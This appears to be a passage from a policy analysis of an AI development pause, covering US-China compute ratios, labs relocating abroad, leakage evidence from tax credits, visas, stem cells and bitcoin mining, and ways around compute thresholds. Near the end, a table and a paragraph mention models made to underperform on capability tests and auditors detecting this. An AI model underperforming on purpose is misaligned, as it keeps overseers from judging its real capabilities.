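American officials have mostly rejected a pause because of China. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies held accountable for their creations but stressed the need to stay ahead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports both statements, along with Amodei's remark that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down.

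Johnson's objection is a good argument against a long halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a pause of two or three months or a slowdown that leaves American research faster than China's.

Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, considers the second possibility. On this view, the important American advantage is a nine-to-one lead in compute, not a few months' lead in research. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, gives a smaller ratio of about six to one, with 77% of compute capacity in the United States and 12% in China.

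With more compute, an American company could let its technical lead shrink while it worked on safety and security, and then match Chinese research speed using a fraction of its chips. It could also move somewhat faster than China and still have compute left over. Parrack adds that pacing may not slow a company much overall, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI's failures in 2026 set it back by weeks or months.

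Compute not used for research could run AI systems throughout the economy and the military. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This would be a real advantage if the two countries' models were about equally good, but less of one if a slightly better model could defeat many weaker ones.

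Under Gan's formula, such a policy preserves the lead if the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because the follower cannot overtake the leader by copying it. In Gan's simulation, the leader can do this by spending 0.86% of its compute on research, compared with 50% at full speed. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1, the minimum would be about 14% if Chinese developers also spend half their compute on research.

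*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes limiting capability research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027, and estimates that this would delay an AI-driven acceleration of research by about a year. The 15% share is just above the minimum needed to stay ahead of a Chinese developer that kept racing. The organisation's earlier proposal left only 5% for capability research, so such a developer would eventually take the lead.

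One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. By ChinaTalk's middle estimate, China has more total compute than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but without smuggled chips and chips rented abroad it would have only about half as much as OpenAI. China could not put all its chips into one project, because its companies need many of them to serve customers. But a determined government could still reduce the American advantage in research well below nine to one.

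Another objection is that export controls might fail. China could then buy the chips it lacks, which would weaken the whole argument. The third is that the United States might lose its lead by accident, for example by underestimating China's unreleased models and restarting too late. A brief loss could be reversible, since an American company would still do research nearly twice as fast from the same starting point. It would be much worse if China could do something decisive in the meantime, such as disabling American data centres.

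### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project wants to use the time before China catches up for negotiations. Lifland wants an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. The government would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Meanwhile, the United States would try to slow China down.

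The plan rests on Lifland's view that making the risk very small is a technical problem that would take many years to solve, far longer than the American lead. A year of pausing alone would therefore be useful mainly for reaching an agreement. Gan's scenario partly supports this order, since waiting for China to join reduces safety only slightly in the first year.

The fallback is risky because if the lead lasts only seven months and the talks take a year, the United States would have to resume from behind. It could reduce this risk by setting an earlier restart date, but China would then have a reason to stall until that date. The AI Futures Project also hopes that China might follow an American pause without an agreement, because China also wants AI development to be safe. In that case, leakage would be negative even without diffusion.

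Chinese reactions so far give little support to that hope. Qi's article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes several commentators who see both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the paper that companies call for a slowdown when staying ahead gets harder: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development.

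An actual pause would answer Ma's main charge, since American companies would have stopped training frontier models. Amodei's proposal does not answer it, and it came with calls for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Anthropic sees no conflict between these restrictions and engaging China on safety. In its two scenarios for 2028, such engagement is most likely if the United States has defended its lead in compute. According to DW, Washington has gone further, with Trump threatening to block American access to Chinese models and Bessent raising the possibility of sanctions over alleged theft.

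Stopping distillation and theft would let a pause safely last longer, but Chinese officials may take the same measures as evidence that the pause is a trick. A government that wanted an agreement might do better to focus on protecting model weights, which any country would do, and avoid public threats.

Official statements may not reflect what Chinese researchers think. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his specialist skills within a year. Liu writes that he keeps working because other companies' models would develop anyway if he slacked off. He also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI, and wants everyone to have cheap access to the most advanced AI. An American pause would weaken his first reason for working, though other Chinese companies would still be competing with DeepSeek. It might strengthen the second by giving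 DeepSeek a chance to reach the frontier first.

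## Whether firms, researchers and data centres move abroad

A company covered by a pause could try to continue its work abroad. This is relocation, in which the same researchers, chips or money move to another country. In replacement, a rival that the pause never covered does more work of its own. Statistics often can't separate the two, because both look like less research in one country and more in another. But a government can do more about relocation, since it has authority over its own companies and often over their chips.

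A team that leaves San Francisco with its code and notes also undermines a pause more than a Chinese follower with the same number of chips would. The team is already at the frontier, whereas the follower would have less to copy during an American pause.

### What holds a frontier lab in place

Electricity supply is the hardest thing to move. In *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?*, a study for the German Environment Agency, Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues (2025) asked whether carbon prices would drive AI data centres out of Europe. They expect little movement, partly because companies care more about getting enough power soon than about its price. Grid connections and new power plants take longer to build than data centres, and some developers may pay a large premium to start early.

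Energy prices affect where data centres locate less than one might expect. At American prices, energy made up about 6% of the cost of developing GPT-4 and 4% for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. In 2022, German data centres spent roughly €2 billion on electricity that would have cost about €0.75 billion in the United States. Yet one expert told Schmid and colleagues that even that year's energy crisis had not led to major shifts from shared data centres in Europe to sites elsewhere.

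Chips are easier to ship than power stations, but exporting advanced AI chips to many destinations requires an American licence, which the US government could refuse if it had ordered a pause. The Gulf states have money, energy and large data centres under construction, but they also depend on American licences for their best chips.

Researchers can move abroad faster than data centres can. A frontier team might need only a few hundred researchers, though they would need visas, many have families, and someone would have to pay for the chips. The leading labs depend heavily on American investors, cloud companies and customers, and the US government could forbid all of them from supporting a lab that had left to escape the pause.

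Laws can also apply to a company or its staff abroad. The European Union's AI Act covers every AI system put into service in the EU, wherever the developer trained it. For this reason, Schmid and colleagues expect no geographic shift from the act. Since 2022, American export rules have required US citizens and residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, even if they work for a Chinese company. A pause could likewise apply to American companies and citizens everywhere.

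Moving also takes time, which limits what a lab could gain from it. If a lab needed 12 months to restart abroad, a one-year pause would end before it had trained anything. Under a two-year pause, it could resume a year early, so time leakage would be at most 50%. A lab that expected the pause could prepare a foreign site beforehand and lose less time.

### Research that crosses state lines

Research moves easily between US states. Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009) studied the tax credits that states give companies for research and development (R&D). Minnesota introduced the first in 1982, and 32 states had one by 2006. Each time a state changed its credit or its corporate tax rate, the cost of doing research there changed relative to other states.

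Wilson used company-funded R&D spending by state from 1981 to 2004. The method compares each state's spending with its own average, and allows for the size of the state's economy, federal research money and national trends. It produces two long-run elasticities:

- **In-state:** when research in a state becomes 1% more expensive, companies do about 2.5% less of it there.
- **Out-of-state:** when research in other states becomes 1% more expensive, companies do about 2.7% more in the state.

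For states of similar size, dividing the second by the first gives a leakage rate of about 110%. Wilson's standard errors give a range of roughly 85% to 135%, so the result is consistent with companies moving all of the affected research. Raising a state's credit by one percentage point increased its R&D by 3% to 4% in the long run, and nearly all of the increase came from other states. Defining "other states" by distance, similar patents or similar industries made little difference.

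Wilson's estimate is less secure than it looks, because its precision depends on representing national changes with a steady trend and a few economic variables. Using a separate control for every year is safer. The out-of-state effect then remains positive, but leakage could be as low as about 16%.

Even so, the study is a warning against a pause by California alone. A lab could move to Texas without visas or export licences, and keep its investors and customers. The move would be legal unless the state's rule applied to companies that merely do business in California.

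Wilson's figures are much weaker evidence about a national pause, because American states, unlike countries, share a labour market and a legal system. Wilson thought multinationals could probably shift research between countries fairly easily too, but left the question open.

### Jobs that followed the visas

American companies hire many foreign engineers and scientists on H-1B visas, which Congress limits. In 2004 the annual limit dropped from 195,000 to 65,000, and companies with offices abroad could respond by hiring there instead. To measure this response, Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, matched visa records to confidential government surveys of American multinationals and their foreign affiliates.

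The first test compared companies that had relied heavily on these visas before 2004 with companies that had not. The heavy users increased their employment abroad by 27% more, according to a summary in NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). A tech downturn around the same time could have affected the two groups differently, although Glennon allowed for separate trends in each industry.

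The second test is more convincing because it relies on chance. In 2007 and 2008, so many companies applied at once that the government held a lottery. Companies that lost more applications through bad luck expanded more abroad. A shortfall equal to 1% of a company's American workforce raised the growth of its foreign employment by 12% to 16%, and the effect was still there five years later.

Glennon estimates that companies created about 0.3 foreign jobs for every visa position they could not fill, or 0.4 in a later version of the study. If each unfilled position meant one fewer job in the United States, leakage was 30% to 40%. If companies hired Americans for half of those positions, leakage was 60% to 80%, because the domestic loss was half as large. Glennon considers 0.3 a lower bound because it leaves out affiliates in new countries, companies founded later and foreign multinationals.

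The companies and workers in this study resemble AI labs and their staff. The effect was strongest in research-intensive companies, and much of the hiring went to India, China and Canada. India and China already had the engineers, while Canada was close and admitted foreign specialists more readily. Microsoft, for example, opened an office in Vancouver, three hours from its headquarters.

But a visa limit restricts only where a company can employ someone. Microsoft could put an engineer in Vancouver on the same project as colleagues near Seattle, with the same managers and computers. Under a pause that bound the whole company, the engineer in Vancouver would have to stop too. If the pause covered only work done on American soil, Glennon's results would apply more directly, and perhaps understate the movement, because the company would be trying to save its main project, not just fill a vacancy.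 Some labs, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, wouldn't need to open a new office.

### Stem cells and the difference between a funding limit and a ban

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Research on new lines remained legal with other funding.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers by American and foreign scientists that cited 16 important early papers in the field. For comparison, they used RNA interference, a method for switching off genes. It was also an American breakthrough of 1998 and spread abroad at a similar rate, but the policy did not affect it.

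American stem-cell research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003, and the field then recovered through work by scientists at elite universities and by Americans with foreign collaborators. Furman and colleagues' interviews suggest that elite universities found other funding.

Neither this result nor the later recovery gives a leakage rate, because the study measures American research relative to foreign research. If Americans would otherwise have done a third of the work, a relative shortfall of 37.5% could mean that American research fell by 37.5% and foreign researchers did none of the missing work (zero leakage), or that it fell by about 29% and they did all of it (100% leakage).

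Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 stem-cell papers up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect on the United States. Americans contributed to 34% of them, the same share as for RNA interference papers. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because scientists worldwide published only 42 papers in the field's first five years, so even a large early loss would hardly show in the total.

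Much of the displaced work stayed in the United States. States began to fund it, providing $250 million in 2007 alone. Publications rose in the states that funded it early and fell in those that never funded it. California eventually produced 30% of American stem-cell papers. Scientists could also join foreign projects without moving. Almost 30% of American stem-cell papers had foreign co-authors, and Americans especially favoured partners in countries with permissive rules.

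There was some replacement too. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people in the field saw American reluctance as an opening for their own countries.

Germany, Italy, Japan and seven other countries came closer to a ban, limiting the research itself, often by law. Scientists there contributed to only 11% of embryonic stem-cell papers, compared with 28% in other stem-cell research and 25% in RNA interference. So work recovered where the government had only stopped funding it, but stayed at less than half the expected share where the research was restricted. Some scientists may have emigrated, in which case their papers would count for their new country, and others may have switched to adult or animal cells. The figures don't show how many did either.

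Withdrawing public money would barely slow frontier AI labs, because they don't depend on government grants. A ban would stop researchers from turning to another funder at home, so those determined to continue would have to leave or work in secret. That is a much stronger reason to move than a tax credit, which only makes one place a little cheaper than another. On the other hand, moving to a state with a better tax credit is legal, whereas a government can punish a company for evading a ban through a foreign subsidiary. The evidence from taxes and grants could therefore underestimate or overestimate how much development a pause would displace, depending on how far the rule reaches abroad.

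### What happened to China's bitcoin miners

China's ban on Bitcoin mining in June 2021 was a test of whether computing moves abroad when a government prohibits it. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the network pays the winners in new coins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, tracked where the hashrate, the total computing power in this contest, went after the ban.

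Bitcoin miners had started leaving China before the ban. China's share of global Bitcoin mining fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. Comparing mining after the ban with mining in 2019 therefore overstates the ban's effect.

At first, most of the machines shut down. Cryptonewz (2021) reported that the world's hashrate dropped by 38%. If China had been running 46% of the total until then, the rest of the world could have replaced at most about a sixth of the lost capacity in those first weeks.

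Rauchs (2021) reported in *Geographic shift* that by the end of August, China's measured share of Bitcoin hash power was close to zero and the United States had taken the lead. According to Blockworks' *China’s Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here’s Why*, the American share had risen from 16.8% to 35.4% since April, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%. Most of this increase would have happened without any machines moving abroad, because the global total had shrunk. If every Chinese machine had shut down and nobody else had added any, the American share would still have risen to 31%, Kazakhstan's to 15% and Russia's to 13%, which is more than Russia's actual share.

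Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) covers September 2021 to January 2022, when the world's hashrate recovered to a new record. The United States had 37.84% of it and Kazakhstan 13.22%. China's share was back up to 21.11% because of a sudden increase in covert mining. If the total had only just regained its April level, nearly half of China's earlier mining was running again despite the ban. Some of it may never have stopped, since August's figure would also have missed miners who hid their location.

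A leakage rate for this period depends on what would have happened without the ban. The next table assumes that by January 2022 the world total had just regained its April level.

| What would have happened without the ban | Leakage rate |
|---|---|
| World total unchanged, China keeps 46% | 100% |
| World total grows by 20%, China keeps 46% | 41% |
| World total grows by 20%, China's share falls to 35% | 4% |

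The last row may be the most realistic about China's share, which had been falling by about 1.5 points a month. But its leakage estimate is fragile, rising from 4% to 24% if the record was 5% above the April level. The data show that a lot of computing can resume somewhere within about seven months, including in the country that banned it. They don't establish that computing simply moves, although the bitcoin ban is often cited as proof of this.

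AI training would probably move abroad more slowly than Bitcoin mining did after China banned it. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can put a few hundred wherever power is cheap, while a frontier training run needs many thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Mining machines are also useless for anything else, so Chinese owners had to export them, hide them or lose their investment. A paused AI company could keep using its chips at home to serve customers.

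Bitcoin also automatically rewards miners who replace lost capacity. The network issues new coins at a fixed rate regardless of how many machines take part, so when 38% of the hashrate disappeared, each remaining machine could expect to win about 60% more coins. A rival AI company might gain customers from a competitor's pause, but it has no guarantee that its revenue would rise that much within weeks.

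### How much AI training could move

Training is in principle easier to move than most computing, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Schmid and colleagues assume that companies could technically have moved 60% of training elsewhere in 2024, compared with 40% of inference. They expect the training figure to fall to 50% by 2028, partly because training uses huge amounts of data. These percentages are informed guesses, as no one had measured them.

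A lack of spare capacity at the destination limits relocation more than technical barriers do. About half of the world's AI computing could technically have moved in 2024, but experts interviewed for the study agreed that AI chips were in use at least 80% of the time, which left room elsewhere for at most a fifth.

Applying this to an American pause gives a rough limit on how much work could initially move abroad. If RAND's shares for the United States and China hold for AI chips, other countries had about 11% of the world's total at the end of 2025, or 1.8 million H100-equivalents. If a fifth of that capacity is spare, it amounts to about 350,000 H100-equivalents. The five largest American developers would idle roughly 3 million if they stopped training, so the spare chips in third countries could take over about 12% of their work.

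Rich companies could outbid other customers for chips already in use. But even if they rented every AI chip outside the United States and China, they could run only about 60% of the work they had stopped. To run more, they would have to build data centres. In a new country, without American help, that would probably take much longer than the record of four months.

Chinese companies already train models abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia, where they can rent Nvidia chips that American export rules keep out of China. Most of their researchers can stay in China and use these data centres over the internet.

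ChinaTalk's middle estimate is that chips rented abroad make up more than a third of Chinese companies' compute. That share isn't a leakage rate, because no one knows how many chips these companies would have had in China without the export rules. The rules depend on where the chips are, so a Chinese company can legally use chips in Malaysia that can't be exported to China. An American pause that covered only data centres in the United States would leave the same gap, and American companies could use it more easily because American cloud providers run data centres around the world.

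Local limits on construction can also push data centres abroad. After Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, developers built heavily in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. Schmid and colleagues list similar temporary bans in Ireland, the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and the United States, and think these may move data centres to less regulated areas. Such bans affect where companies build next, but rarely make them abandon a data centre that is already running.

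### Threats to leave and what companies did

AI companies have warned several times that regulation would drive them away. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI later opened offices in several EU cities and signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

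In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, arguing in part that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever the developer was based. The governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction was not tested. California passed a lighter law the next year, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

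Companies have more often kept products out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images from the EU, citing unclear rules. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, and some Italians got round the block with software that hid their location. Both cases concern who could use a model, and neither company had been training its frontier models in the places affected, so there was no such training to move.

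Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that investment flows toward regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. That may be true of well-designed rules that let companies keep working, but a halt to training would stop the activity that investors would be paying for. Rich countries also tend to have both more regulation and more investment, so the pattern alone doesn't show that regulation attracts investment.

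Companies seem to carry out threats to move when they would lose little by moving. In the visa dispute, the software company Carbonite said that if it couldn't bring people to the United States, it would hire them in Canada and Europe, and Glennon's data show that many multinationals did that. Opening an office in Vancouver cost them little, while OpenAI would have lost a market of about 450 million people by leaving the EU. If a pause applied only on American soil, a lab could move its training abroad and go on selling to Americans. If the pause also barred companies that trained elsewhere from the American market, a lab that left would lose most of its customers.

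## Shifting to training methods the rule does not cover

If a pause bans training runs above a certain size, a lab can stay where it is and train smaller models, train existing models further, or run models longer on each question. This resembles the leakage of emissions within a country, except that the developer obeying the rule would often do the extra work itself.

### What the existing thresholds count

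A rule needs to name something that an inspector can check, preferably before the model exists. Nobody can reliably measure a model's capability in advance, but a developer can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would perform 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in about 23 days.

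*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes compute as simple to measure but an imperfect proxy for risk. A compute threshold can miss small models with dangerous skills and catch large ones that have none.

The European Union and California both use compute thresholds, but neither stops anyone from training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

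Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations to produce safety frameworks, report incidents, set up internal governance and protect whistleblowers. The law's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks in the future.

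The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations already, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Few developers would shrink a frontier model to avoid reporting requirements. A ban at the same level would give them a much stronger reason to look for gaps in how the rule defines training compute.

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer throws away. The guidelines exclude exploratory experiments, the training of auxiliary models that score a model's attempts, and the training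 of any larger model from which the new one learns. These exclusions make sense for deciding who must file a report, but under a ban, a paused lab could move its chips to the excluded work.

The guidelines are also lenient toward outside companies. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a ban on training above 10^26 operations made the same allowance, an outside company could add about 3 × 10^25 operations to a model already at the limit.

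### How makers of cars and chips responded to narrow rules

*Unintended Consequences from Nested State and Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2012) simulated a plan by 14 American states to limit greenhouse gases per mile from new cars. Federal rules already required each manufacturer's national sales to meet a minimum average fuel economy. A manufacturer that sold more efficient cars in the 14 states could therefore sell less efficient ones elsewhere and still meet the federal average. In the simulation, this shift offset 70% to 80% of the emission cuts from new cars in the 14 states.

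The same could happen with tradable computing allowances for AI. If California halted its labs while a national limit stayed fixed, those labs could sell their unused allowances to labs in other states. If the limit was tight enough that other labs wanted all of them, increased computing elsewhere would offset California's entire reduction.

A rule can also leave out older products. Fuel-economy standards make new cars more expensive, which raises the value of used ones, so owners keep them longer. Jacobsen and van Benthem found in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015) that when a used car's value rises by 1%, the rate at which owners scrap such cars falls by about 0.7%. In their model of a fuel-economy standard, this response eliminated 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings. A lab that cannot train a new model will likewise get more out of its old one and, unlike most car owners,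 can keep improving what it has.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Within about a month Nvidia was offering the A800, which had the same processing power as its restricted A100 but slower links that kept it below the second limit. Nvidia later made a similar version of the H100, the H800, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

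A year later the government dropped the test for link speed and tightened the limits on processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on the government's scale, just under a limit of 2,400. Its processing power was only about 15% of the H100's, although its fast memory made it good at inference. Nvidia fitted its chips to both rules, but only the 2023 rule removed most of what a buyer needs for training. A developer that designs around a limit may still lose a lot of capability, depending on what the limit measures.

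### Getting more from models that already exist

The simplest substitute for a larger training run is more computation at inference, which does not count toward training thresholds. A model can reason for longer, try several answers and check them, or work with copies of itself. This suits valuable problems whose answers someone can check, but the extra computation is repeated for every question, so it is a poor substitute for a better model when there are millions of users. It also mostly draws out skills the model already has.

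*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, not counting improvements in chips. Barnett points out that a model that is dangerous only with a great deal of inference might need large data centres that inspectors would already be monitoring.

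Reinforcement learning after the main training run replaces more of that run. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The first reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as they would have with ten times the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The gain may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to grade. Today's frontier models already include this gain, so a paused lab would have to find further improvements of the same kind.

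A rule that limits only pretraining, as Anthropic's six-week delay did, lets developers shift to other training methods. Counting reinforcement learning towards the limit, as SB 53 does, prevents much of this shift. But a model already at the limit would then need an exemption for even a small safety update, and inspectors would have to check that the developer did not use the exemption to add capabilities.

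Distillation can bring a developer close to the existing frontier with very little compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. However, a distilled model usually cannot go far beyond its teacher, the model it learns from. If the largest available teacher took 10^25 operations to train, distillation lets developers reproduce its skills with less compute but does not by itself produce new ones.

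Under a cap on run size, distillation could matter most as a way to reset the compute count. The EU guidelines do not count the compute used to train the teacher model, so a developer could distil today's best model into a new one that starts with a low total, then use the rest of its allowance for reinforcement learning. Counting part of the teacher's compute would reduce this advantage, but it would be hard to decide how much to count when a model learns from several teachers.

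### More efficient methods and new architectures

Researchers also keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less training compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute required falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and most estimates rest on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, fits a trend wherever at least three models reached the same capability, each with less compute than any model before it.

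MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell faster between 2023 and 2025, by 16-fold to 60-fold a year including post-training. A simpler comparison suggests a slower fall, of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad knowledge test.

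A lot of this progress may come from better data. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they care about. They can do all of this under a cap on run size, and a paused lab could assign more people to it.

A new architecture, the basic design of a model, could bring a larger jump. The Transformer, which nearly all language models use, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In tests that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to this change and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more as training runs get larger. The evidence is thin, since the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and the paper extrapolates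 from them to 10^23.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research that found the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If this pattern holds, a cap would also limit what developers could gain from new designs, because they could test designs at small scale but could not learn which worked best above the cap.

### AI systems doing the research

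AI systems can also look for better methods, and they run on inference compute, which a limit on training runs does not restrict. Epoch AI sees early signs of this in work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in spring 2025 and about 8% a year later.

Tadepalli models whether such research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. This would require two things. First, AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or people will slow down the rest. Second, AI must do more research per chip, or its fixed computing power will be spread over more and more tasks. The second condition requires each doubling of cumulative research to at least double efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is a 2.1-fold increase, just above that threshold.

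Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, a figure that Tadepalli warns is not a probability. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. A sustained acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest improvement and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

These results do not show what AI researchers could do under a cap. The model assumes that neither training compute nor compute for experiments limits research, but a pause would restrict at least one of them. AI systems could still run unlimited small experiments if the cap applied only to run size, but they would have to compete with human researchers for chips if it applied to all research compute.

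### How long a cap on run size delays a capability

Suppose a rule caps each training run at 10^26 operations, including later training. Suppose also that developers would otherwise be about to reach a dangerous capability with a run of 10^27. They now have to wait until better methods reduce the compute it needs to the level of the cap:

delay in years = ln(*M*) / ln(*f*)

Here *M*, the size of the run developers would have needed divided by the cap, is 10. The required compute falls by a factor of *f* each year. Epoch AI's best guess for *f* is also 10, which makes the delay exactly one year.

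The next table shows how much the answer depends on *f*. The last column gives the time leakage of a three-year cap.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Delay if the cap stays in place | Time leakage of a three-year cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 0% |
| 2.23-fold | 34 months | 4% |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 67% |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 80% |

In the tenfold case, two of the three years are lost even if the cap covers every developer in the world and all of them obey it. Epoch AI calculated the 2.23-fold figure from the research on architectures. The 2-fold and 50-fold rows are the ends of Epoch AI's own range.

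The cap would delay more distant capabilities for longer, because developers would have used larger runs to train them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a capability due a year later would need a run of 5 × 10^27 operations, and the cap would delay it by about 20 months instead of 12. As long as both trends continued, each year of normal progress would take about 20 months.

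To prevent the capability altogether, the government would have to lower the cap as methods improved. If they improved tenfold a year, a cap of 10^26 would have to fall to 10^23 within three years. The European Commission considers 10^23 a typical amount of training compute for a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Such a limit would cover many harmless projects and, as Barnett notes, would eventually require governments to monitor very small groups of chips.

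The tenfold figure probably overstates how fast developers would advance under a worldwide cap. It mostly measures how quickly later models match a capability that some developer has already reached, often with a larger model available as a teacher. Under the cap, nobody would have that larger model. Gains that appear only in larger training runs would also stop. Researchers have never had to find improvements while the largest runs stayed the same size. On the other hand, paused labs would move people from building larger models to improving small ones.

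If everyone obeys the cap, a delay of one to three years therefore seems more likely than seven months. If one developer outside the cap trained the larger model and sold access, the others could learn from its outputs, and the shorter estimates would become more relevant.

### What each kind of limit leaves open

A government could instead limit the total compute a company uses for research, the measured capability of its models, or the risk that outside assessors think the company is creating.

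| Limit on | What it still allows | What inspectors have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each run | Many smaller runs, experiments, inference and AI-led research | All the training that went into each model |
| Total research compute | Better methods, and research passed off as other work | What every chip is doing |
| Measured capability | Skills the tests miss, and models that underperform on purpose | Test results for unreleased models |
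| Assessed risk | Any progress the assessors consider safe enough | Almost everything the company does |

A limit on total research compute removes the advantage of splitting one large run into several small ones or of calling training an experiment. But a lab could pay an outside company to generate and grade training data with the lab's own models, and record the compute as customer use. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It would also require labs to publish their safety research, so a lab that disguised capability research as safety work would have to share the results with its competitors.

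If a rule limits the share of compute a lab can spend on research, the lab could also buy more chips to restore its research speed, as Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A lab whose share was cut from 50% to 15% would need 3.3 times as many chips to do as much research as before. Limiting the amount of research compute instead of the share would prevent this, but the government would have to decide how much each lab gets.

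A capability limit applies however a model gains a skill, including through inference if the tests allow the model enough time. But testers can find that a model is too capable only after someone has trained it, and Barnett argues that other governments could not verify that a developer had deleted every copy. Developers might also make models underperform on tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research.

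A government could also restrict what capable models may do. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely risky and having companies reallocate resources once they cross one. The AI Futures Project's nine-month waiting period for models used in research slows automated research directly, though it still lets human researchers train larger models.

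The AI Futures Project considers a limit on assessed risk the best design if a government can run it well. A company could meet such a limit by choosing a safer but less efficient type of model, which none of the compute limits would reward. A risk limit also leaves fewer technical gaps, but it depends on judgements that companies will try to influence and that a government could use to punish a company it dislikes.

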